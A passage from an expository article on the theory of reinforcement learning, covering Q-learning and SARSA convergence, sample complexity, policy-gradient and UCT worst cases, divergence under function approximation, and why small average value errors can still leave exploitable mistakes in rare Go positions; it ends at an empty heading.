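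Formal proofs also force their writers to spell out steps that people take for granted. Zhang needed about 1,000 lines, a tenth of the project, to prove a formula for an average that a human reader would accept at once. Sometimes a missing detail matters. Yang's *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos* examines a theorem about actor-critic learning, in which a program learns a policy and its values together. Neuroscientists often cite the theorem without one of its assumptions, that certain quantities stay bounded. Yang showed that the learning process can diverge without this assumption, and checked a corrected version of the theorem in Lean, relying partly on results proved in a companion library.

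More proofs may soon be formalised this way. Zhang judged in November 2025 that language models couldn't yet do such a project with little human help. *ProofLoom* (2026) describes a fully automated system of AI agents that rebuilds convergence proofs in Lean. The system starts from a published algorithm and its proof, taken from the neighbouring field of stochastic optimisation.

### Learning from the actions actually taken

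Q-learning's target uses the entry for the next action with the highest estimated value, even if the agent then takes a different one. *SARSA*, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, uses the entry for the action the agent actually takes next. Its values therefore account for the reward the agent loses by experimenting.

*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives a small example in which the best action changes if the agent must keep exploring. With γ = 0.9, going right from one state is worth 75.8 and going left 74.9, so right is optimal. But going right leads towards a state that has an action with a large penalty. An agent that explores on half of its moves will sometimes take that action by accident, which changes the values to 58.6 for right and 58.8 for left and makes left the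 better choice.

For SARSA to converge to Q*, exploration must therefore fade, but slowly enough that the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often. Singh and colleagues prove that SARSA with a table converges under these two requirements, along with conditions on step sizes and rewards like those for Q-learning. One schedule that works is to explore with probability c/n on the nth visit to a state, where c is between 0 and 1. With c = 0.5, the agent explores about 3.7 times on average in its first 1,000 visits to a state and about 7.2 times in its first million. Exploration becomes ever rarer, but the total grows without limit. Because the agent also comes to act on its best estimates, both its table and its behaviour during learning become optimal. Singh and colleagues also show that if exploration never fades, a common class of exploring agents learns the best policy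 available to an agent that must keep exploring in that way.

These conditions are sufficient for a guarantee, but a program can become very strong without meeting them. Singh and colleagues mention that Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which they call the world's finest, during training always chose the move that looked best, so their theorem doesn't apply to it.

### Adjusting the policy directly

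*Policy gradient* methods change the policy itself instead of reading it off a table of values. In the simplest version, the program stores one adjustable number θ for each state and action and chooses actions with the *softmax* formula:

probability of a in s = e^θ(s, a) / Σ e^θ(s, b)

The sum runs over all actions b in s, so a higher θ makes an action more likely. The program then computes how a slight change in each θ would affect the expected return, and moves every θ a small step in the direction that raises the return.

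This could fail because the slope is nearly zero wherever the policy almost always picks the same action. Suppose a single decision offers one action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0. If the policy picks the better action with probability p, the slope for that action's θ is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p = 0.001. A program that almost always picks the wrong action therefore improves very slowly at first, and in a task with many decisions it isn't obvious that it will ever correct its mistakes.

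Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that the policy gradient method converges to the optimal values if training starts from every state with some positive probability. They left open whether it must converge without that condition. For Go, the condition would mean starting some training games from every possible position.

The theorem also assumes exact slopes. Computing them requires knowing every reward and transition probability, but a program that learns by playing has to estimate the slopes from its games. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei et al., 2020) later added a rate of convergence to the result.

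### From small errors to good play

No program runs forever, so in practice the question is how well an agent plays with a table that is only close to Q*. The *greedy policy* for a table picks the action with the highest entry in each state. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that if every entry is within ε of Q*, the greedy policy's return from any state falls short of the optimum by at most

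2ε / (1 − γ)

To see why, suppose the best action is a but the table ranks b higher. The table undervalues a by at most ε and overvalues b by at most ε, so b is worse than a by at most 2ε. The agent may make a mistake of this size on every move, but the loss from each successive move is discounted by another factor of γ, so the total loss is at most 2ε × (1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals the bound.

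With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.02 / 0.01 = 2. A loss of 2 is minor if the agent can earn up to 1 on every move, because the highest possible return is then 100. But if it can earn 1 only once, at the end, no policy can lose more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

A policy can also lose very little return and still fail completely. Singh and Yee warn that with a low discount factor, a policy that never reaches the goal may score almost as well as one that goes straight there. If γ = 0.5 and the shortest route takes 20 moves, the reward of 1 at the end is worth about 0.000002 at the start, so an agent that stays put loses only that much.

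The bound allows for the worst case, and a nearly converged table often does better. In the corridor, the smallest gap between the two actions is in cell 1, where going right is worth 0.81 and going left 0.729. If every error is below half of this gap, or about 0.04, the greedy policy is exactly optimal. Every finite MDP has a smallest gap, unless all actions are equally good. So when Q-learning converges in a discounted task, its greedy policy becomes exactly optimal after a finite number of updates and stays that way. But someone who doesn't know Q* usually doesn't know the gap or the errors either, so they can't tell whether this has happened.

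The errors can sometimes be bounded without knowing Q*. Singh and Yee describe a way to do this by applying the Bellman operator once and finding the largest change in any entry. If that change is δ, no error is larger than δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a largest change of 0.0001 guarantees errors of at most 0.01. The test has to cover the whole table, and doing it exactly requires knowing the rewards and probabilities.

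### Why half a point is enough in a board game

The formula 2ε/(1 − γ) gives no bound when γ = 1, because it divides by zero. Mastin and Jaillet note that researchers have found similar bounds for undiscounted tasks of limited length. The reasoning above gives a loss of at most 2ε per move, so over 100 moves with ε = 0.01 the total could again reach 2, which is the whole difference between winning and losing.

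Deterministic games allow a much better guarantee, because the true value of a position can only be −1, 0 or 1. Suppose a program estimates the value of every position for itself and always moves to the one with the highest estimate. Let v be the value of its best move. Any move that gives up some of this value leads to a position worth at most v − 1. If every estimate is wrong by less than one half, then

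estimate for the best move > v − 1/2

estimate for any worse move < (v − 1) + 1/2 = v − 1/2

The best move therefore always has a higher estimate than any worse move. The program may choose another move of equal value, but it never worsens its position, so its play is perfect. Small errors in the estimates don't add up over a long game, because none of them changes the result.

Go with a komi of 7.5 has no draws under superko, so every position has a value of −1 or 1. Value estimates with errors below 1 are therefore accurate enough to choose optimal moves. The program only needs to identify which side is winning, but it must do so correctly in every position that play can reach.

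Neither guarantee would hold if the worst error were replaced by the average error. In a game with a million positions, a program could have exact estimates for all but one, a lost position that it values as a win. Its average error would be 0.000002, but if an opponent could make it choose between moving to that position and taking a draw, it would move to the lost position.

Q-learning avoids this problem in the limit because the agent keeps trying every action in every state, including states that ordinary play rarely reaches. This drives even the largest error in the table to zero.

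## How much experience and computation do the guarantees require?

Watkins and Dayan's theorem puts no limit on how long Q-learning takes to converge. For a program whose training ends after a month, we need a result that bounds the error after a given number of *samples*. A sample is one observation of the reward and next state that follow an action.

The early proofs held the size of the task fixed and let the number of samples grow without bound. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that such proofs give little guidance on how much data a large task needs. Most of the theory that addresses this question is less than twenty years old. Its central quantity is *sample complexity*, the number of samples needed to guarantee, with high probability, an error below a chosen level ε.

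### The cost of filling a table

The simplest case gives the agent a simulator. The agent can choose any state and action and see a random result, as often as it likes, so it never has to find its way to a state. Suppose there are |S| states and |A| actions, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. To bring every table entry within ε of Q* on the hardest tasks, even the best method needs a number of samples of the order of

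|S| × |A| / ( (1 − γ)³ × ε² )

This leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The product |S| × |A| is the number of table entries, each of which needs its own samples. The ε² appears because averaging away noise takes four times as many samples to halve the error. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future moves that matter.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the cost for each state-action pair is

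1 / (0.01³ × 0.1²) = 10⁶ × 10² = 10⁸

or a hundred million samples. An error of 0.1 is small in this task, because a return can be as high as 100.

*Model-based* methods can reach this bound. They count how often each next state follows each action, treat the frequencies as the true probabilities, and compute the best policy for the resulting model. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019) showed that this approach finds policies as good as any method can guarantee from the same amount of data. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proved that two variants are optimal with as few as about |S| × |A| / (1 − γ) samples, or 100 per pair in the example. With fewer samples, no method can find a useful policy for the hardest tasks.

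Ordinary Q-learning needs more samples. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* that the number it needs grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), which raises the figure in the example to 10¹⁰ samples per pair. They showed that this many samples is always enough, up to the omitted factors, and built a task with only four states and two actions where Q-learning needs at least that many.

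Q-learning needs the extra samples because it overestimates values. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, but noise makes each estimate either +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.5. Q-learning uses the highest estimate in its target, and bootstrapping passes the excess back to earlier states. When each state has only one action, there is no maximum to take, and Li and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed then grows with only the third power of the effective horizon. A version of Q-learning that reduces the noise also achieves this.

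These are all worst-case figures, and an easy task can need far less. For the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the best-method formula gives 100,000 samples per pair, or 600,000 in total. But an agent that knows the corridor is deterministic needs only six samples, one for each pair, to calculate the whole table exactly.

### Step sizes that take forever

The convergence theorem allows many step-size schedules, and Q-learning converges far more slowly with some than with others. Even-Dar and Mansour proved in *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (2003) that with a step size of 1/t at update t, the time Q-learning needs can grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). With a step size of 1/t^ω, where ω is between 1/2 and 1, the time grows only as a power of 1/(1 − γ).

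A task with one state and one action is enough to see the difference. The action always pays 0 and leads back to the same state, so its correct value is 0. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the table starts with an estimate of 1. Each target is 0.99 times the current entry, so an update with step size α multiplies the entry by 1 − 0.01α. The number of updates it takes to bring the entry down to 0.1 depends on the schedule:

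| Step size at update t | Updates needed |
|---|---|
| 1/(1 + 0.01t) | 900 |
| 1/t^0.8 | about 200 million |
| 1/t | about 10¹⁰⁰ |

All three schedules meet the theorem's conditions, and the task has no randomness. With step sizes of 1/t, the entry shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.01, so reducing it to a tenth of its initial value takes about 10¹⁰⁰ updates. The fastest schedule in the table is one of the two that Li and colleagues used for their bound.

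Chen and Maguluri describe a similar trade-off for a wider class of algorithms. Step sizes proportional to 1/t give the best convergence rate if the constant of proportionality is large enough, but convergence can be arbitrarily slow if it is too small. Step sizes that shrink more slowly than 1/t give a worse rate, but that rate doesn't depend on choosing the right constant.

### Reaching the states that matter

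Without a simulator, the agent also has to reach each state through its own actions. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* (Wen and Van Roy, 2013) shows how many episodes this can take in a longer version of the corridor. The agent starts at the left end of a row of N states, and an episode lasts N moves. It earns a reward only if it goes right N − 1 times in a row. If all estimates start at zero, common exploration methods effectively choose moves at random until the first reward, which takes 2^(N−1) episodes on average. For 50 states, that is about 560 trillion episodes.

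Optimistic initial estimates solve this problem. If every entry starts at 1, the highest possible return, the agent rates untried actions above those that have fallen short of that value. The number of wasted episodes then grows only in proportion to the number of states, so slow learning on this task is due to the exploration method and can be avoided.

Even with good exploration, an agent may visit some states much more often than others. A guarantee for the whole table depends on the rarest state-action pair, and Chen and Maguluri derive a bound for Q-learning that grows with the inverse cube of that pair's frequency. That many samples is enough, though they note that the bound isn't the best possible. Even with a better bound, rare pairs would still take many moves to sample. If a pair comes up once in a million moves, collecting 10⁸ samples of it takes about 10¹⁴ moves.

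### One visit to every Go position

Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions on a 19×19 board. Because the game is deterministic, trying a move once in a given position is enough to learn what it does. Game programs also usually know the rules. Wen and Van Roy point out that when a program knows how its environment works, the only remaining difficulty is computation.

The convergence theorem requires trying every move in every state infinitely often, but no Go program will ever try even one move in more than a tiny fraction of Go's states. If a billion computers had each examined a billion positions per second since the Big Bang, they would have covered about 4 × 10³⁵ positions, a negligible fraction of the total. Superko makes the number of states larger still.

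### Proving a result without visiting every position

A player who starts from an empty board doesn't need to know what to do in every position. To prove that Black can force a win, we need only one winning move for each position where Black is to move, but we have to check every reply by White. Suppose every position offers b moves and a game lasts d moves, with d even. The full tree has b^d lines of play, while the proof has to cover

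1 × b × 1 × b × … = b^(d/2)

which is the square root of the total. With ten moves per position and games of four moves, this reduces 10,000 lines to 100.

The square root is the best case, because it assumes that the search always tries a winning move first. If it tries a losing move first, it has to establish that the move loses before trying another. Takizawa used this kind of pruning for Othello and ran a preliminary search to choose which moves to try first. His proof needed far fewer of Othello's roughly 10²⁸ positions than earlier researchers had predicted.

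If pruning reduced the number of Go positions to its square root, about 10⁸⁵ would remain, still far too many to search. This is only a rough guide, since nobody has proved that a solution of Go must be that long. Some games have very short solutions. For example, when players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, a player wins by always leaving a multiple of three. This rule works for a pile of any size, and the proof takes a few lines.

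Nobody knows a rule like this for Go. A program could in principle learn one and play perfectly after visiting very few positions, but the theorem about tables gives no reason to believe that any program has done so. A guarantee would have to come from a theory of *generalisation*, the use of experience in some states to estimate values in others.

### When a short formula gives the exact values

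Suppose a program describes each state-action pair with d numbers, called *features*, and Q* is exactly a weighted sum of them. The program is given the features and has to learn only the d weights, however many states there are, so we might expect it to need few samples.

This is correct in a fully deterministic task. Wen and Van Roy designed an algorithm that keeps track of which weights fit its experience and acts on the most optimistic of them. If an episode goes as well as predicted, the agent has behaved optimally. If it goes worse, the result rules out some of the remaining weights. Each such episode works like a new equation for the d unknown weights, so at most d of these episodes can occur. With 100 features, the agent behaves suboptimally in at most 100 episodes, even if the task has more states than Go.

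This guarantee can fail with even a little randomness. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved that some tasks require exponentially many samples in d or in the length of an episode, whichever gives the smaller number, even when Q* is exactly linear in known features and the program has a simulator.

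Their proof constructs a task in which one good action is hidden among many others. A space with d dimensions contains exponentially many directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other. In each state, every action has features that point in one of these directions, and the hidden weights point along one of them too. The action that matches the weights has a higher value, while all the others look nearly the same, so trying a wrong action reveals almost nothing about which one is right. Near the end of an episode, even the difference between the right action and the others becomes exponentially small, too small to detect through the noise in the final rewards, which are the only random part of the task.

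Having enough data doesn't always make the computation feasible. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies tasks with deterministic transitions, a fixed number of actions, and optimal values that are linear in a small number of features. A moderate number of samples is enough to determine a good policy, but no fast algorithm can find one in every case unless NP = RP. If NP = RP, randomised algorithms could quickly solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe to be intractable. The proof turns a logical formula into a reinforcement learning task, so a fast learning algorithm could also quickly tell whether the formula can be true. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) strengthened the result to a nearly exponential lower bound on computing time for tasks with deterministic transitions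 and random rewards.

Go has no random transitions or rewards, so the exponential bound on samples doesn't apply to it. Wen and Van Roy's guarantee is hard to apply to Go because it assumes we know features whose weighted sum gives Q* exactly. One feature for each position and move would work, but then d would exceed 10¹⁷⁰ and the weights would just be the table of values again. Nobody has found a short list of features that gives Go's values exactly.

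### Policy gradients can stall

Policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, can also converge extremely slowly. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed tasks in which the number of updates is at least of the order of

(1/η) × |S|^(2^(c/(1 − γ)))

where η is the step size and c is a positive constant. The method takes this long just to bring the average shortfall in value below 0.07. The conditions are otherwise favourable: the program computes every slope exactly, training starts equally often from every state, the initial policy gives every action the same probability, and no state has more than three actions.

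The task is built around a chain of states in which each state can improve only after others have. The number of updates a state needs is at least about the 1.5th power of the number needed by the state two places before it. If one state needs 1,000 updates, the state two places later needs at least about 32,000, and the next two at the same spacing need about 5.6 million and 13 billion. After ten of these two-place steps, the number is above 10¹⁷⁰.

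Mei and colleagues had proved that the error of this method eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. The two results are compatible because their bound contains a factor, which can be enormous, that depends on how unlikely the best actions become during training.

*Natural policy gradient*, a variant that rescales each update, avoids the problem when the slopes are exact. It needs on the order of 1/((1 − γ)² × ε) updates, or about 100,000 for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, regardless of the number of states. Li and colleagues note that this variant underlies PPO and TRPO, two widely used training methods. Their bound therefore applies to one update rule on specially designed tasks and doesn't predict how long a typical training run will take.

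### A search that turns back too soon

Many Go programs also search ahead before each move. UCT, a rule for choosing which line of play to examine next, scores each move by its average result so far plus a bonus for rarely tried moves. If the search runs forever, it tries every move infinitely often, so it eventually finds the best line. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, showed that finding it can take an extraordinarily long time.

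Their example gives a choice at each step between stopping and continuing. With 23 steps, stopping at the first gives a reward of 22/23, stopping at the second gives 21/23, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing all the way gives 1. Early results make going further look worse, so the search keeps returning to the first few stopping points and almost never tries the later steps.

Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proof and extended the argument to the search rule used in AlphaGo and AlphaZero. For a chain of D steps, this rule needs at least

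2^(2^k) tries, where k = D − 1 − 2 log₂(cD), rounded down

before it first finds the reward of 1. Here c is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. With D = 23 and c = 2, k is 10, so the search needs at least 2¹⁰²⁴ tries, or more than 10³⁰⁸. A complete binary tree of the same depth has only 2²³ lines of play, about 8 million, and a computer could check them all one by one.

The calculation assumes that the program's neural network rates stopping and continuing as equally promising at every step. Orseau and Munos also point out that in a deterministic task, a search could skip lines it has already finished, and their bound wouldn't apply to it.

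UCT has worked well in Go with only the limited number of tries available during a game. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) observes that the worst-case results don't explain this success. One reason may be that good moves in ordinary positions often look promising early. A search can exploit such regularities, but this makes it vulnerable in positions that lack them. Coquelin and Munos offer a safer rule with much larger bonuses. Its worst case is only singly exponential in the depth of the tree, but it can spend exponentially long trying two moves almost equally often, even when every line after one wins and every line after the other loses.

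## What changes when a neural network replaces the table?

The proof that Q-learning converges relies on each table entry being updated separately. In a neural network, states share weights, so an update that corrects one value can make others less accurate, including values used to compute later targets. This can make the estimates grow without limit, even with unlimited data and a formula far simpler than a neural network.

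### Two states and one weight

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, gave an example with two states and no choices. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 always leads back to itself. Every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The program computes both values from a single weight θ, using θ for state 1 and 2θ for state 2. Setting θ to 0 would make both values exactly right.

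In a simplified version of the example, the program updates only state 1. The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which is 0 + γ × 2θ. If γ = 0.9, this equals 1.8θ, and an update with step size α gives

new θ = θ + α × (1.8θ − θ) = (1 + 0.8α) × θ

With α = 0.1, θ grows by 8% per update. If it starts at 1, it reaches about 2,200 after 100 updates, although the correct value is 0. A smaller step size only slows the growth. With α = 0.01, θ takes about 970 updates to reach the same size.

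The estimate for state 1 never catches up with its target because each increase in the estimate raises the target by 1.8 times as much.

The original example updates both states at each step. The program computes a target for each state and picks the new θ that minimizes the sum of squared errors. This multiplies θ by 6γ/5, which is again 1.08 when γ = 0.9. The weight diverges whenever γ is above 5/6, even though the fit counts both states equally.

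### Three ingredients

The divergence in this example depends on three things, which researchers together call the "deadly triad". The program uses function approximation, so one weight sets two values. It bootstraps, so its targets contain its own estimates. It also learns *off-policy*, meaning it updates states in different proportions from those in which the policy it is evaluating would visit them.

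Removing any one of the three stops the growth. The table below shows what happens over 100 updates with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, if the values of the two states start at 1 and 2:

| Method | Effect of an update | Value of state 1 after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | multiplies θ by 1.08 | about 2,200 |
| A separate table entry for each state | moves the entry for state 1 towards 1.8 | 1.8 |
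| Actual total reward as the target | multiplies θ by 0.9 | 0.00003 |
| Updates in the order the agent visits the states | multiplies θ by 1.08 once, then by 0.96 each time | 0.019 |

The table method stays stable but doesn't reach the correct value, because the program never updates state 2, so that state's entry stays at 2. If the program also updated state 2, both entries would converge to 0, as the theorem guarantees.

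In the last row, the agent passes through state 1 once and then stays in state 2. Each update in state 2 reduces θ, because the target is 1.8θ and the current value is 2θ. If the program instead alternated updates between the two states, each pair would multiply θ by 1.08 × 0.96, or about 1.037, and θ would still diverge.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, proved a general convergence result for *linear* approximation, where each value is a weighted sum of fixed features. The weights converge if a program evaluates one fixed policy and samples states as often as that policy visits them in the long run. If the sampling frequencies are unrelated to the policy, the weights can diverge.

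The reason is that following the policy for one more step doesn't change the long-run frequencies. If we measure error by its mean square, weighting each state by its long-run frequency, the values of the next states have the same error as the values of the current ones, and discounting makes it smaller. A least-squares fit with the same weighting doesn't undo this reduction, so repeated updates bring the weights to a single solution.

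Q-learning can't easily use this result. Its targets assume the agent will next take the action it rates highest, but the agent sometimes explores instead. A program playing a game as large as Go needs approximation, but it can avoid bootstrapping by training on the final outcomes of games. Each outcome depends on every later move as well as the position being evaluated, so it is a noisy measure of that position's value.

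SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, comes closer to meeting the condition. In *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008) proved that linear SARSA converges if the agent keeps exploring and its policy changes only gradually as the weights change. But SARSA can reach Q* only if exploration fades. As it fades, a tiny change in the weights can switch the agent from one action to another, and the theorem no longer applies. Geoffrey Gordon had shown in 1996 that linear SARSA can then alternate between policies forever, which is called "chattering".

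### Why the largest error can grow

The two-state example also shows which step of the table proof fails. The largest error starts at 2θ, in state 2. Applying the Bellman operator gives both states a target of 1.8θ, so the largest error shrinks by a factor of 0.9, as in the proof. The program then chooses the weight that best fits both targets, 1.08θ, which gives values of 1.08θ and 2.16θ. Fitting increases the largest error from 1.8θ to 2.16θ, above the original 2θ.

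An approximation can't enlarge errors this way if each of its estimates is an average of target values. If no target is wrong by more than e, no estimate is either. The formula in the example isn't an average, because it gives state 2 twice the value of state 1.

The simplest averaging method is *state aggregation*, which divides the states into groups and stores one value per group. *Feature-Based Methods* proves that a suitable learning rule always converges with this method. The accuracy of the result depends on the groups. If the true values within each group differ by at most e, the learned values are within

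e / (1 − γ)

of the true ones. A policy that picks the best-looking actions according to these values loses at most

2γe / (1 − γ)²

compared with the optimal policy. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the learned values could be off by 1, and the policy could lose up to 198. If no reward is above 1, the highest possible return is only 100, so the second bound guarantees nothing. The paper shows that some tasks reach these bounds exactly, but suggests that such cases may be rare in practice.

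### What researchers can prove about linear Q-learning

When Q-learning uses a weighted sum of features instead of a table, convergence is the exception. Kara (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*, lists three special cases in which it does converge:

- The rewards and transition probabilities are themselves exactly linear in the features.
- The actions the agent takes while exploring tell it enough about the actions it would take if it always chose the best-looking one.
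- The features divide the states and actions into separate cells, as in state aggregation.

In 2008, Melo and colleagues proved a version of the result about exploration. In November 2026 they released a corrected version of their paper with a repaired proof and a new condition, which compares the features of the actions the agent takes with those of the actions that look best. If all actions in a state have feature vectors of the same length, the condition can hold only when γ is below about 0.71. A reward ten moves away would then count for at most about 3% of an immediate one. Melo and colleagues write that their condition "will seldom be met in practice", though Q-learning may converge without it.

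Q-learning can fail to find Q* even when its features can represent Q* exactly. Kara's review of earlier work says that exact representation is enough, but *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026) disproves this with a task that has only two states and two actions. The goal is to minimize the total discounted cost, with γ = 0.75. The learner estimates Q* as a weighted sum of two features, the first of which is the exact Q* table, so weights of 1 and 0 give a perfect answer. But the learning process has another stable solution close to 0 and 1, and with those weights the agent takes the wrong action in one state. From the paper's costs and probabilities, we calculate that its expected cost from that state is 6.56, compared with 2.92 for the optimal policy.

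The bad solution persists because the agent's usual experience is consistent with it. The agent's estimates are almost exactly right for the actions it normally takes. For the better action in the problem state, it estimates a cost of about 8.5, but the true cost is 5.1, even if the agent then returns to its usual policy. The agent explores on only about one move in a thousand, so it rarely finds this out.

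With a table, those rare tries would eventually correct the estimate, because nothing else changes that entry. Here the same two weights also determine the values of the usual actions. Updates for those actions are hundreds of times more frequent, and they pull the weights back.

Mehta and Meyn ran Q-learning 500 times from the same initial weights, chosen so that about half the runs would end near each solution. The wrong solution disappears if the agent acts completely at random during training. But they also give examples with a single weight in which a fixed exploration policy makes the estimates diverge or leaves no solution for them to converge to, so acting at random isn't a general remedy. They suggest training several times and keeping the best policy. This helps only if at least one run finds a good policy, and it doesn't show whether the best one is optimal.

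These runs settle on a wrong answer. Mehta and Meyn prove that with one weight, the estimates always settle under the kind of exploration they study, though different runs may settle on different values. With two weights, existing theory can't rule out an endless cycle, and with more than two, the behaviour may be even more complicated.

### Stable but not optimal

Researchers have had more success in proving that the weights don't grow forever. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) studies ordinary linear Q-learning with a special exploration rule. The agent usually favours actions with high estimated values, but once the weights are large, only their relative sizes affect its preferences, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change how it acts. The paper proves that the average squared size of the weights then falls below a fixed limit, and it bounds how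 fast this happens. Sean Meyn had shown in 2024 that the weights eventually stay bounded under this rule.

*Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the instability as a feedback loop. Approximation errors make the weights grow, larger weights make an ordinary agent choose more greedily, and greedier choices exploit the errors, which increases the weights again. The special rule breaks the loop by preserving some exploration even when the weights are large. The theorem by Liu and colleagues also requires the agent not to explore too much, so that its behaviour stays close to the policy its targets are based on. This limits the mismatch that caused the divergence in the two-state example.

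A bounded estimate can still be wrong. Liu and colleagues prove that, for tables, a similar exploration rule brings the estimates to Q*. For linear Q-learning, they prove only that the weights end up in a bounded region, and the bad solution in Mehta and Meyn's example lies in such a region.

Other methods change the algorithm to get a stronger guarantee. Many programs compute their targets from a *target network*, an older copy of the weights that changes only slowly, so a target doesn't move as soon as the program updates an estimate. Chen and Maguluri describe a version of linear Q-learning that combines a target network with *truncation*, which cuts off estimates that are too large. This version is stable, and the number of samples it needs grows with 1/ε², as it does with a table. But the guarantee holds only up to an approximation error that more data doesn't remove.

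Wang (2026), in *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation*, builds stability into the formula. One operation compresses the targets into a smaller set of numbers, and another reconstructs values for all states from those numbers. Neither can increase the largest error, so the Bellman operator still shrinks it and the estimates converge to a single solution. How close this solution is to Q* depends on how well the compressed form can represent the true values. In a neural network, Wang applies the method only to the last layer and keeps all the earlier layers fixed.

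Another approach directly minimises the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation, accounting for how the target changes with the weights. In the two-state example with only state 1 updated, the mismatch is 0.8θ, so reducing it brings θ to 0. Mehta and Meyn show that this method can also have two stable solutions in their task, one of them wrong. When transitions are random, the method needs either a model of the task or a more complicated procedure to estimate the slopes correctly.

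### From weighted sums to neural networks

A neural network in effect learns its own features, so they change during training instead of staying fixed as they do in a linear formula, and the theorems above don't cover it. Chen and Maguluri call the deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network) one of the most successful practical algorithms. They add that theory doesn't yet fully explain how Q-learning behaves with function approximation.

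Engineers often try to control the weights with *regularisation*, which penalises large weights. Manek and Kolter (2022) show in *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning* that this can fail. In their three-state example, the true values are 1, 2.2 and 1.05, and a formula with two weights can match them to within 0.0001. Yet for certain sampling frequencies, the error of the learned values can be arbitrarily large.

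Adding a penalty doesn't always help. For some sampling frequencies, the program never does better than guessing 0 for every state, at any penalty strength. In another case, the error becomes arbitrarily large when the penalty's strength is close to 0.063. A small penalty shifts the estimates slightly, and bootstrapping can magnify that shift. Manek and Kolter found similar problems when they trained a neural network on a task with nine states.

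The examples use sampling frequencies chosen to make training fail, so they don't show how often it fails in practice. Many networks train successfully despite the deadly triad. But the theorem for tables doesn't explain their success, and we can't use it to work out how far a network's policy is from optimal.

### Small on average, large where it matters

Even when training is stable, it usually reduces an average error. Go programs modelled on AlphaZero train their value estimates on the final results of games, which avoids the feedback from bootstrapping. They typically minimise the *mean squared error*, the average of the squared differences between estimates and results over the positions in the training games.

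Suppose a position comes up once in a billion training positions, and the network values it at 1, a certain win, when the true value is −1. The error is 2, and its contribution to the mean squared error is

2² / 10⁹ = 4 × 10⁻⁹

If all the other estimates were exact, the network would look almost perfect by this measure. A test on a million random training positions would miss the mistake 99.9% of the time. But an opponent who can steer the game towards that position may be able to exploit the mistake every time.

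The network may even reduce its average error by getting the rare position wrong. Suppose it can't distinguish a common position worth 1 from a rare one worth −1, so it has to give both the same value. If the rare position makes up a fraction p of the cases, the value with the smallest mean squared error is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

With p equal to one in a billion, this is 0.999999998. The network has met its training objective, yet its estimate for the rare position is almost as wrong as possible. More games with the same proportions wouldn't change this. The network would need to learn to tell the two positions apart, but training does little to teach it this because the improvement in the average is tiny.

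A low average error still gives some protection against opponents whose games resemble the training games. If a new opponent reaches each position at most C times as often as it occurred in training, the mean squared error against that opponent is at most C times the training error. With C = 2, the bound is only twice the training error, so a very accurate network stays accurate. But for an opponent who reaches the one-in-a-billion position every time, C is a billion for that position, and the bound on the mean squared error is 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁻⁹ = 4, which allows an error of 2 in every game.

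The guarantee of perfect play described earlier requires errors below one half in *every* position, or below 1 in Go with no draws. A low average error ensures this only if it is too small to include even one large error in the rarest position. In Go, many positions never appear in training, so errors there don't affect the average.

The program's own choice of moves can also make errors matter more. A Go player often has around 200 legal moves. Suppose that each losing move has a 1% chance of looking like a win to the network, independently of the others. In a position with 200 losing moves, the chance that at least one looks like a win is

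1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

A program that picks the move with the highest estimate will tend to find these errors. Searching ahead can expose many of them but can also find new ones further on. Not every position is dangerous, because a truly winning move may still have the highest estimate. But even if only 1% of move estimates are wrong, the estimate for the move the program picks can be wrong much more often.

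### When the optimal policy is known

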